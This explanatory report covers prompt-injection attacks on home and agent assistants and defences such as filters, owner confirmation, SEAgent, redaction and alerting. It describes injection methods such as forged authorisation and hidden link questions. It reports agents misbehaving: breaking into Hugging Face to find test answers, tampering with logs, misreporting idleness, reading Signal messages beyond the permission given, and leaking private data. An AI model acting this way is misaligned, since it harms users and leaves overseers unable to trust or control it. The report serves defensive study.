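In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two of Meta's filters on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one email claimed that somebody had already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

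The test emails were hard for the filters to detect because the filters look for phrases meant to override the assistant's instructions, and these emails had none. A filter that reads only the email also has no information about what the user has authorised. But attackers can choose to write such emails, so relying on a filter alone is still risky.

Filters can also fail by blocking too much. In a home, the television may produce something that resembles a command, with no attacker involved. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 short clips of such situations, only three of which called for the assistant to act. They assumed that a simple detector, which reacts to a wake word or a body position, would act in all 17. By contrast, most of the nine AI model set-ups they tested carried out none of the three required actions, and all nine missed a real fall.

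The highest-scoring set-up refused everything, which was the right response in 14 of the 17 clips, or 82%. A buyer who hears that a product blocks nearly all attacks should therefore ask how many genuine commands it carries out. The test used only 17 clips and a few fairly small models, so it can't show how a leading assistant would behave.

### Asking the owner first

Confirmation leaves the decision to a person. If the assistant must ask before it opens a window, planted text alone shouldn't be enough.

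SafeBreach's second attack got the owner to say "yes" without knowing what they were approving. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026) describes two versions. In one, a message combines a harmless question in the owner's language with a contrary instruction in a language the owner can't read, and the owner agrees to the part they understand. In the other, the attacker puts the real question inside a link, which Gemini did not read aloud, so the owner hears something harmless and unknowingly says yes to the hidden question.

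Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that planted instructions can arrive in a phone notification, for example from WhatsApp or Slack. According to IT之家, the attack could have operated home devices and changed the phone numbers in a victim's contacts. A log would have recorded the owner as having agreed.

Google responded with a better filter, which stops the known versions of the attack. But as long as an outsider's words can shape the confirmation question, the confirmation is only as reliable as the filter. A safer design keeps those words out by having the vendor's ordinary software, rather than the language model, write the question from the command waiting to run. The question might read, "Unlock front door? The assistant has just read an invitation from an unknown sender." The owner answers by pressing a button in the app, because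 a spoken "yes" could be the answer to a different question.

Approval fatigue can make even a well-written question ineffective. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, one model asked the user in 82% to 100% of clips, depending on how much information it had. When they repeated one of the set-ups five times, the model changed its decision in 16 of the 17 clips, so its frequent questions came from instability rather than caution.

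### Fixed rules on which data may influence which action

A program outside the model can block certain combinations of inputs and actions without judging the text itself. For instance, it could prevent the assistant from opening a door after reading a stranger's message. Permission systems such as AC4A check what an agent may do, while this kind of rule also takes into account what the agent has read.

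In January 2026, Ji, Wu and colleagues built such a program, SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what programs may do and those programs cannot change it. Military computers have long used this method to keep secret files from people without clearance.

SEAgent gives every tool five labels:

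- **object:** whether the tool works on something local, external or physical
- **action:** whether it reads, writes or executes
- **sensitivity:** low, moderate or high
- **integrity:** whether its output is trusted or unfiltered
- **privacy:** whether its output is general or personal

Other agents and the databases that an agent searches get some of the same labels. While the assistant works, SEAgent draws a map of where information has flowed. The attack on the front door would go like this:

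1. The owner asks about today's meetings, and SEAgent draws an arrow from the owner to the assistant.
2. The assistant reads the calendar, which carries the labels "external" and "unfiltered". SEAgent draws an arrow from the calendar to the assistant.
3. The planted text leads the assistant to request the unlocking tool, which carries the labels "physical", "execute" and "high".
4. Before the tool runs, SEAgent finds a path from an unfiltered external source to a sensitive action. A rule forbids that path, so the door stays locked.

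The wording of the invitation makes no difference because SEAgent doesn't interpret it. Telling the assistant to wait for a "thanks" shouldn't work either, because SEAgent clears the assistant's memory after every exchange. If it brings back old text, it also redraws the arrows for that text.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two standard collections of attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and on ordinary tasks from a third collection.

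| Test | No defence | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 39.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: physical harm, text planted in a tool's output | 21.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: physical harm, text planted in a database | 80.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary two-tool tasks done correctly, memory off | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary two-tool tasks done correctly, memory on | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| All ordinary tasks done correctly, memory on | 73.0% | 68.3% |

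They also showed it stopping an attack in which a search agent from an unknown developer asked a smart-lock agent to open the door. They worked through only this one case because no large test of such attacks existed.

The zeros are impressive but depend on correct labels. An AI model proposed the labels and people corrected them, and the labels stay fixed while the system runs. SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks, both because the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest relabelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also let strangers' text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

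SEAgent also reduces performance by more than the modest amount Ji and colleagues describe. With memory on, which a household assistant needs for any conversation longer than one exchange, it produced about a third fewer correct results on two-tool tasks. In the tests with several cooperating agents, Ji and colleagues measured speed and task success without enforcing any rules, so those results don't show how the rules affect either.

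For a camera owner, the gaps in SEAgent's rules matter more. SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids. Its main rule covers only writing and executing, so planted text could still lead the assistant to look through the nursery camera. Another rule stops sensitive personal data from going out by email, but in the Gemini study the meeting titles left through a web address. An owner could add a rule keeping footage from any tool that sends data outside the home, but that would also stop her from sending her insurer a clip of a broken fence.

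SEAgent can also be set to ask the user instead of refusing, and the user can answer "always allow this pattern". An owner who chooses that answer when a calendar entry opens the garage for a delivery also allows a stranger's calendar invitation to open it in the same way.

### Whether any defence can be complete

Ji and colleagues also attacked a rival defence called CaMeL, which plans its steps from the owner's request before the assistant reads any outside text. An owner asks it to give her daughter access to the front door and says the daughter's ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker has planted a different ID in the message, so the attacker gets access. The plan never changed, and the owner did want the assistant to use what the message said.

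Cases like this are the basis for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's claim that agents may always be open to attack. They borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is right or wrong depending on the situation: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. For the front door, the argument runs as follows:

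1. Whether the assistant should grant access depends on a fact that the message only claims, namely that the ID is the daughter's.
2. An attacker can write a message that makes the same claim falsely.
3. If the assistant can't check the claim, the true message and the false one look identical to it.
4. It therefore grants access with the same probability, p, in both cases.
5. It wrongly admits the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the daughter with probability 1 − p. The two always add up to 1.

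If an assistant can't tell attackers from daughters and grants access 30% of the time, it admits 30% of the attackers and turns away 70% of the daughters. A more cautious assistant would admit fewer attackers but turn away more daughters.

The arithmetic is correct and almost trivial, so the result depends on the third step. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that such look-alike cases exist in every system, and that a trusted way of checking the claim removes the problem. They predict that claims nobody can check will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

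Their main experiment supports that prediction for email. One AI model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for something like a summary, and revised each email until the assistant sent a reply. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. Emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 also fooled GPT-5.4, unchanged, in 63.3% of cases.

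However, the assistant's instructions barred it from asking the user whether to send a reply, which ruled out the most obvious check. It also couldn't search the user's sent mail, where the forged message would have been missing. So the experiment shows how badly an assistant does when it has to rely on its own judgement, which is a good reason not to build one that way.

The theorem is also consistent with SEAgent's zeros, because a fixed rule sets p to 0 for a sensitive action that follows unfiltered text. The rule blocks attackers on that path, but it also blocks the daughter until her mother types in the ID herself. Telling the model about the rule does not enforce it. In a test with no attacker, GPT-5.2 sent unapproved messages to outsiders in 65% of cases, and in 12% even after the user had said that such messages needed approval.

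### Actions that nobody can undo

An office that handles hundreds of emails a day can't check every claim by hand. A front door needs to open for an unexpected visitor perhaps once a week, so checking takes little effort there, and a mistake does far more harm.

Suppose wrongly opening a door costs $5,000 on average, turning away a genuine visitor costs $50, and asking the owner costs $1 of her time. The figures are made up, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, always opening the door costs about $5 per request, always refusing costs about $50, and always asking costs $1. If one in 100 is an attack, opening and refusing each cost about $50, and asking still costs $1.

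An assistant that considered only the average outcome would open the door to strangers as long as attacks were rare. But attackers control how often they attack, and they would send more requests once they learned that the door opens. Asking the owner is better in both cases, provided the owner reads the question.

Permissions for physical devices should therefore depend on whether the owner can reverse a mistake. The rules below would apply whenever the assistant has read something from outside the household in the same conversation.

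| Requested action | Can the owner undo it? | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a light | Yes | Allow, and tell the owner |
| Turn up the heating | Mostly, apart from the energy used | Allow up to a set temperature |
| Unlock a door or open a window | Not once somebody has come in | Ask through a button in the app |
| Start a video call or send footage | No | Refuse |
| Delete recordings | No, unless there is a copy | Refuse |
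| Raise an alarm after a fall | A false alarm, yes; a missed fall, no | Allow without asking |

The fall alarm is the exception because failing to act is the mistake that can't be undone. Zhang and colleagues propose that a physical sensor detect the fall and an AI model then filter out false alarms. In their own recordings, every model failed to raise the alarm for the one real fall, so a model that could cancel the alarm could have left someone on the floor. It would be safer to let the sensor call for help directly and have the model add a description of what the camera shows.

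An owner can check which kind of protection a product has without planting any instructions. She can ask the assistant to read out today's calendar and then, in the same conversation, to unlock the front door. If the product has a fixed rule, the app will ask her to confirm, even though she made the request herself. If the door unlocks without confirmation, only the model's judgement protects it from instructions planted in a calendar invitation.

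## Limiting what an AI system sees, keeps and passes on

An AI assistant that asks permission before unlocking the front door can still pass on what it sees through the doorbell camera. If the owner lets it check the camera for a parcel, it also gets a picture of the courier and anyone who walked past. The owner's token specifies a camera, an action and an expiry time, but it doesn't limit what the assistant does with the picture afterwards. The assistant could describe a passing neighbour in a complaint form or save a note about her, and the camera's server couldn't block either action because neither involves a request to it.

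### Judging one doorbell recording

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity also helps to distinguish acceptable uses of a recording from unacceptable ones. It judges a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type and conditions of sharing. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is needed for a delivery but not for a product-support request.

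A camera records a 30-second clip of a courier leaving a parcel while a neighbour walks past with her child. It sends the clip to its owner, who wants to know whether the parcel has arrived. Few people would object to that, but changing one element at a time changes how acceptable they would find it.

| What changes | The new flow | Does it still fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, unasked, sends the clip to the courier company, as the owner might have done herself | No, because she hadn't decided to complain |
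| Recipient | The owner posts the clip in a street chat group | Doubtful, because the child is in it |
| Subject | The clip shows a nurse visiting the house opposite | Doubtful, because it hints at somebody's illness |
| Type | The assistant turns a month of clips into a list of when the neighbour goes out | No |
| Conditions | The vendor keeps the clip to train face recognition | Not without agreement from the people in it |

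People will disagree about some of these answers, and the theory has no formula for settling them. But *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) cites research by Apthorpe and colleagues in which people held quite detailed views about what a home device may pass on, depending on the recipient and the purpose. It also cites tests in which even strong language models revealed information they should have kept secret in that situation. An owner is therefore better off deciding in advance, through settings that apply before the AI system receives anything.

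### Recording less and processing it on the device

Anything a home camera doesn't record needs no protection later. The owner can point the camera at the doorstep instead of the street, black out the neighbour's windows, switch off the microphone and record only when something moves. However, the recordings will then show less context. If a thief parks across the road, the camera will show him at the door but not the number plate of his car.

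The next choice is where to analyse the video. A camera that recognises parcels with its own chip doesn't need to send video to the vendor. However, a small chip can only run a small model, which may spot a parcel but be unable to answer a question such as when the dog walker came by. The owner may also need to buy a newer camera.

Once the camera has analysed the video, it can send the assistant an event, which is a short message with fixed fields, instead of the video.

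### "Parcel at 14:05" compared with an hour of footage

The message "parcel at 14:05" takes up 15 bytes. An hour of video at an assumed two megabits a second takes up 900 megabytes, or 60 million times as much. Even at one frame every ten seconds, the assistant would receive 360 pictures in that hour.

| Question | The event | The hour of footage |
|---|---|---|
| When did the parcel arrive? | 14:05 | 14:05 |
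| Who brought it? | No answer | The courier's face and uniform, perhaps the van's plate |
| Is anyone at home? | No answer | Often clear from the lights, the car and whether anyone opens the door |
| Who else passed? | No answer | Neighbours, children and visitors, with times |
| Did it arrive damaged? | No answer | Perhaps |

The event contains the answer to the owner's question and almost nothing else. It also cannot include a stranger's words, so nobody can insert an instruction by holding a written sign up to the camera.

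The amount of data is a poor measure of harm, though, because a series of events can reveal a routine. If the camera also reports when someone takes the parcel indoors, a month of messages may show that nobody gets home before 18:20 on weekdays. A burglar could use that more easily than 700 hours of video. The assistant should therefore receive only today's events unless the owner asks for more.

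The owner then can't check the answer or ask a new question later. If the camera mistakes a rubbish bag for a parcel, nothing in the message would reveal the mistake. The camera could keep the clip for a day in storage that she can open but the assistant can't.

### Blurring, deleting and limiting searches

Some jobs need pictures, such as finding out how a shop window broke. Blurring faces lets the assistant see what happened with less chance of learning who was there, but clothes, gait and number plates can still identify people. In a house with four residents, a blurred figure who leaves at eight every morning isn't anonymous. Blurring also hides the face of whoever broke the window, so many owners will want to keep the original. If they do, the blur protects people only from those who can't open the original.

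Shorter retention limits what an intruder gets from breaking into an account once. An account that stores 30 days of video exposes ten times as much as one that stores three. But if a theft happens on the first day of an owner's two-week holiday, a three-day system will have deleted the recording before the owner returns, unless it saves clips around an alarm for longer. Deletion also has to cover text, because an assistant's clip descriptions, evening summaries and saved notes can outlast the video and are easier to search.

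In large networks, the most powerful function is a search across many cameras. Looking for one person on 50 cameras over 30 days covers 36,000 hours of footage, while checking one camera for an afternoon covers about four. A guard may need to check a single camera every week but almost never need to search across many.

A cap on each search doesn't stop anyone from combining many small searches. The server would have to add up what each account has looked for, which means keeping a sensitive list of the people searched for. A cap also slows the search for a missing child, when every camera matters. A second member of staff could be allowed to lift the cap.

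### What agents put into their requests

None of these settings covers information that the AI system needs for one job and might use in another. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests where it names a tool and fills in fields, as a person would on an online form. The user often sees only a summary such as "claim submitted", not what the fields contain.

In August 2026, Dong and colleagues tested whether agents put private facts into such fields after being told not to. In each session, a model received an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and had to draft neutral background for a product offer. The form had fields for all four facts, although the task didn't need them. In most sessions the model also received a memo that described the facts as required. The mildest memo was a request for age information if available. The strongest, supposedly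 from a compliance manager, was an order to fill in the fields even if another instruction was to leave them out.

The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four levels of privacy instruction and ran each combination once on each of five models, for a total of 120 sessions. The table shows the number of sessions, out of six for each model, in which the model copied at least one of the four facts.

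| Privacy instruction | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Share as little as possible | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Don't send these four facts | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Don't send them for this purpose, whatever a memo claims | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

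Clearer instructions reduced disclosure overall, but the effect varied widely between models. The strictest instruction stopped both DeepSeek models from disclosing anything but made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.6. When a model disclosed something, it usually disclosed most of the profile, averaging 3.25 of the four facts.

With six sessions in each cell, one session changes a rate by 17 percentage points, so the table can't rank the models. Haiku's low count is also less impressive than it looks, because the software could recover a filled-in form from only 14 of its 24 responses. It found disclosures in five of those 14, or 36%. All the people were invented and no form was sent, so the experiment shows what models propose to send, which another program could still have blocked.

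Reading the models' explanations would not have been enough to catch the disclosures, because the DeepSeek models disclosed facts in 26 sessions without ever writing that they were making an exception to the rule. Dong and colleagues also made 60 further calls to the two DeepSeek models to look for subtler misuse, in which someone's income affects another answer, such as which product tier to offer, without being copied into it. They found no sign of this.

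Their remedy is a checking program between the model and the tool. It applies a definition that resembles contextual integrity, with the purpose made explicit:

violation = the fact was in what the model had read, AND the model put it in a field, AND the policy doesn't allow this combination of source, fact, purpose, destination and field

Suppose the doorbell assistant fills in a claim for a missing parcel and adds "nobody home until 18:20" to the notes. The owner allowed the assistant to have this information, and the courier's form accepts it. But the policy allows only the delivery time and order number in a claim to the courier, so the program removes those words before sending the claim. Somebody has to write that policy, and a free-text notes field is the hardest kind to check because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

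### Filtering a shared screen

It is harder to limit what an AI system sees on a shared screen than through a doorbell camera, because the screen shows whatever the user opens next. A guard who shares her screen to get help with the camera console may also show the AI assistant an email or a password.

The design that Negi and Beshane published in September 2026 places a filter between the screen and the assistant. It has separate controls for what the assistant may observe, retain and say. In their example, a screen shows a support ticket number, a secret key and a planted instruction to reveal the key. The filter would work like this:

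1. Before the model sees the text, the filter leaves the ticket number in place and replaces the key and the instruction with labels.
2. The assistant may save the ticket number in its memory, but the filter refuses to save anything of the same type as the key.
3. The filter checks the assistant's answer and holds it back if the key appears anyway.
4. The log records each decision without recording the key.

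The researchers tested the redaction step on 480 made-up screens like those software support staff see. They displayed each screen in a browser, degraded the image as a video call would, and ran text-recognition software on it. PerceptFence removed 889 (91.8%) of the 968 secrets and personal details that were still readable. Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, removed 58.1%, and gitleaks, which looks for leaked keys, removed 17.9%.

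PerceptFence removed 97.4% of the secrets on three kinds of screen that the researchers had set aside while writing the rules. It also removed about a quarter of the words the assistant needed for its task, a loss that a support worker would notice. This is the clearest measurement of how much useful information filtering removes.

The 79 secrets that got through matter more than the percentage suggests, since a single working key can open a system. Deliberately disguised secrets are even harder to catch. In a separate test, the researchers hid secrets by splitting up digits, swapping in look-alike letters or encoding the text. Of the disguised numbers that both tools are built to find, PerceptFence removed 82.8% and Presidio 18.3%. On the remaining cases, PerceptFence removed 15.4% and Presidio 23.8%.

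Negi and Beshane acknowledge that their program, PerceptFence, doesn't capture a live screen, store anything between sessions or connect to a real assistant. In their large tests, they found no added protection from the memory and answer controls. An AI agent drafted both the test screens and some of the redaction rules, which may have made the rules fit the screens unusually well. PerceptFence filters text, so a camera console would need something else to hide the faces in the video.

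### How Muse read Signal messages

Screen-reading assistants are already on people's phones. Meta's agent Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, though she had not knowingly connected the two apps, according to her account, which Reuters published on 18 November 2026. A longer version in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, describes tests with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, in which testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device.

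| Device | What Muse did |
|---|---|
| Android phone | Read the messages in the phone's notifications |
| Mac | Used tools for disabled people to open Signal, took screenshots and extracted the text |
| iPhone | Could not get the messages |

Meta offers a tool, Connector, for choosing which apps Muse may use. On the Android phone and the Mac, Muse bypassed it by using broad permissions granted during its initial set-up. Muse could read Signal messages without breaking their encryption because the phone or computer had already decrypted them for their owner. The testers asked Muse for the messages, so their results show what it could access. The evidence that it also accessed messages without being asked is the employee's post.

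Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts said Muse has to see and use people's computers to work for them. Meta also told Ars Technica that its employees and the public use different versions of Muse, according to UA.News' *Meta employees report possible Muse access to Signal chats*.

Meta's main reply, that people explicitly grant the permissions Muse uses, may be accurate for Android, where users must allow an app to read notifications. But the employee was complaining about what Muse did with that access. Agreeing to let an app see notifications is very different from agreeing that it may read a sister's private message and act on it, and the sister had agreed to nothing. The reply also fits badly with an earlier case. Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* says that Muse read the technology writer Jason Aten's messages on his Mac after he had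 explicitly refused permission, which Meta called a bug.

Apple had tightened its rules on 16 November in a test version of macOS, closing the route that Muse had used on the Mac. The change also introduced new permissions that give agents similar abilities with more warnings, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). Permissions that people had already granted stay in force, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, so Mac owners still have to review them.

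Signal announced its own countermeasure on 20 November. It targets the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini, which read whatever is on the screen (Whittaker, 2026, *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*). On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots of its chats by default. On Android, it turns the block on when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. A reporter who took a screenshot for Help Net Security got a picture of Signal's logo on a white background (*Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, 2026).

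Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomes Signal's change as a useful new barrier, partly because people only have to update the app to get it. The change also prevents them from taking ordinary screenshots, although iPhone users can pause the block for ten minutes.

Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete, because an agent might still find messages in the device's files. In a footnote quoted by TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*, she writes, "We cannot reliably block screenshots on macOS." Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* adds that the screenshot block doesn't stop other companies' agents from reading notifications, and that it can't protect a message on the other person's phone if that person has turned the block off.

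Signal's update blocks neither of the routes Muse took in the tests. Muse read notifications on Android, which the update doesn't cover, and it used a Mac, where the update isn't available. Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give every app a simple way to refuse AI systems access to files, notifications and the screen.

Camera apps have the same weakness. A doorbell alert may contain a picture or description of the visitor, which any agent that can read notifications receives even without permission to use the camera. Owners can turn off alert previews and check which apps may read notifications. Since iOS 27.2, iPhone users can also block Siri AI from reading specific apps, according to It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*. That setting applies only to Siri AI.

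### Staff who search for their own reasons

People with valid logins also use data for purposes it was not meant for. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, used a network of licence-plate readers made by Flock Safety to track his former girlfriend. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that he had looked up her car 164 times and her new boyfriend's car 64 times in about four months.

The system prompted for a reason each time, and the police chief entered legitimate-sounding ones, such as a missing child or a drug investigation. The log therefore recorded his name, both plates, the times and the reasons he gave. It didn't show that the reasons were false, that he knew the driver, or what he did once he knew where she was.

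The repeated searches were easier to detect than the false reason given for them. Few real investigations require 164 searches for the same plate, so a simple count of searches per plate would have singled out her car within weeks. To check the stated reason, a reviewer needs a case number that leads to a real case file. Officers sometimes have to search before anyone has opened a file, but they could add the number the next day. The reviewer also has to be someone the chief doesn't manage.

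An AI search assistant could make the reasons even less informative. If an officer types a question and the assistant fills in the form, it may enter a plausible reason that the officer never gave. The officer should have to write the reason, and the log should keep the original question beside it.

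## Detecting and stopping an AI system that exceeds its permission

The log in Sedgwick recorded all 164 of the police chief's searches for one car, but a log stops nobody unless someone checks it. Checking matters more with an AI agent, which can make 164 requests in a few minutes. Anyone who lets an agent use cameras has six things to do, the first three of them before anything goes wrong:

1. Log each access somewhere the agent cannot change.
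2. Set alerts for unusual devices, amounts and hours.
3. Restrict where the agent can send data.
4. Revoke its credentials when nobody can explain an alert.
5. Preserve the evidence.
6. Notify the people and organisations affected.

The best-documented failures at each step come from AI companies that lost track of their own agents in 2026.

### A log the agent cannot change

The vendor's server or a gateway should write the log, because an agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. Grok Bot told its owner it had been idle on a day when it had made twelve requests. In tests at OpenAI, agents tried to falsify their records.

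Those agents had found ways to cheat on a hacking test and wanted the automatic scorer to accept the results. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent days on this and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the outside investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the agents faked the text they submitted while a separate system kept the real record.

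Besides the usual details of an audit log, a camera's log should record whom the agent acts for, how much video the server sent and which requests it refused, but not the access token. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents requesting a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which put their queries and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read.

A broken log usually shows up as missing entries. If an assistant that normally opens a camera five times a day has no entries for Tuesday, either nobody used it or the logging has stopped. The owner can find out by asking the assistant for the front-door picture, noting the time, and looking for the matching entry. She should also try to delete that entry with the assistant's credentials, which should fail.

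### An alert threshold for one camera

Suppose the assistant opens the front-door camera five times on an average day, and each opening is independent of the others. The daily count then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events. The chance of exactly k openings in a day is

P(k) = e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ ÷ k!

The false alarm rate for a threshold is the sum of the chances of every count at or above it. The miss rate depends on how much the agent does beyond its normal work, so the table shows the chance of an alert on a day with five extra openings and on a day with one.

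| Alert at this many openings a day | False alarms | Chance of catching five extra openings | Chance of catching one extra opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49 a year | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | 12 a year | 56% | 7% |
| 12 | 2 a year | 24% | 1% |
| 15 | 1 in 12 years | 3% | Under 0.1% |

A household could tolerate a threshold of ten, which produces about one false alarm a month and still misses 44% of the days with five extra openings. A vendor with 100,000 such households would get almost 3,200 false alarms a day at that threshold. A threshold of twelve would still produce about 545 a day, more than a small team could investigate properly.

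Real households are also less regular than the formula assumes. Three deliveries in one afternoon produce a burst of openings, so false alarms will be more common than the table shows. It is better to collect a few weeks of data on normal use before choosing the number.

No threshold in the table reliably catches a single extra opening, and one is enough to see whether anybody is at home. Other rules do better there:

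- **Device:** the assistant normally opens one camera, so any request for a second one should raise an alert, even if the server refuses it. This rule gives no false alarms until the owner changes the assistant's job.
- **Hours:** if the owner only ever asks between 7:00 and 22:00, one opening at 3:00 stands out.
- **Length:** five openings of ten seconds and five openings of two hours give the same count. The alert should also add up the minutes of video.
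- **Monthly total:** one extra opening a day is almost invisible in daily counts. Over 30 days the expected total is 150, and an alert at 180 would catch the extra 30 openings about half the time, with a false alarm in roughly 1% of months.

If an agent opens the right camera five times at the usual hours and then sends the pictures to someone else, it triggers none of these rules, and only a limit on outgoing data can stop the transfer.

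When there are too many alerts, people close them within seconds and write nothing down. A shortage of alerts is harder to notice because everything seems fine, so somebody has to trigger one deliberately from time to time and check whether it arrives.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

Several of OpenAI's alerts worked during a July 2026 test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately in sealed environments, but according to Greenblatt, about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board. Tom's Guide reports that roughly 700 were involved in the attack. The agents reached the internet, collected credentials that other people had left exposed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They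 ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked on a problem. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

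If an owner asks a camera assistant who took a parcel and no camera covers the spot, the assistant cannot answer. A run of refused access requests may be the first sign that it is still trying, and should raise an alert before any request succeeds.

The technical report makes it possible to follow what OpenAI noticed and when.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
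| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared service | Staff found a serious compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected them to Hugging Face |

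The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. The responders identified the right test but had no reason to think that hacking activity from a hacking test was a problem. OpenAI says the significance of the message board wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

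Hugging Face detected the attack itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, and that it had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe.

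OpenAI's monitors read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, attributing the alert to the hacking test would not have been enough on 27 June unless the responders could also show that the test was staying within its limits.

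OpenAI claims that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company improved its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after the break-in, and the same monitors could miss a different kind of misbehaviour.

The 30-minute rule suits cameras well, because pausing a parcel assistant causes almost no disruption. The pause can also be automatic. At OpenAI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI systems sort almost all first alerts and can trigger a few limited responses, while people make the high-impact decisions. Suspending one assistant's token is a limited response, since the owner can quickly restore it. A fall alarm should run on a separate credential so that suspending the assistant doesn't switch off the alarm.

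### Restricting where data can go

A parcel assistant needs to contact the camera vendor's server and the owner's phone. A firewall can allow those two destinations and block the rest. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) recommends such lists of approved destinations, along with strong authentication.

A network block has to work in practice as well as on the network diagram. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all traced break-ins by their models to test environments accidentally left connected to the internet.

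| Company | What went wrong in the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The environment was online, and in one case an invented target had the same name as a real company's website | Got into the production systems of three organisations, in three incidents involving different Claude models |
| Meta | A configuration mistake gave the model internet access | Used a flaw in an outside service and changed a company's internal systems |
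| Google | A configuration mistake in a May test put a Gemini model online | Got into systems at three companies, using public information and guessed credentials |

The same testing firm, Irregular, was involved in all three. OpenAI has described a similar break-in during an Irregular test, in which its model found and used credentials for a real site. OpenAI says Irregular paused the tests and the affected parties were notified. Because the four cases share a testing firm, they aren't independent failures of containment, but they do show that models from four companies, once online by mistake, went on to enter other people's systems.

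A tester can check whether outbound connections are restricted by trying to open an unrelated website and upload a harmless file from the computer where the agent runs. Both attempts should fail and appear in the log. Another warning sign is an agent sending more data than its task could need, such as 200 megabytes when the task only requires the answer "yes, it's here".

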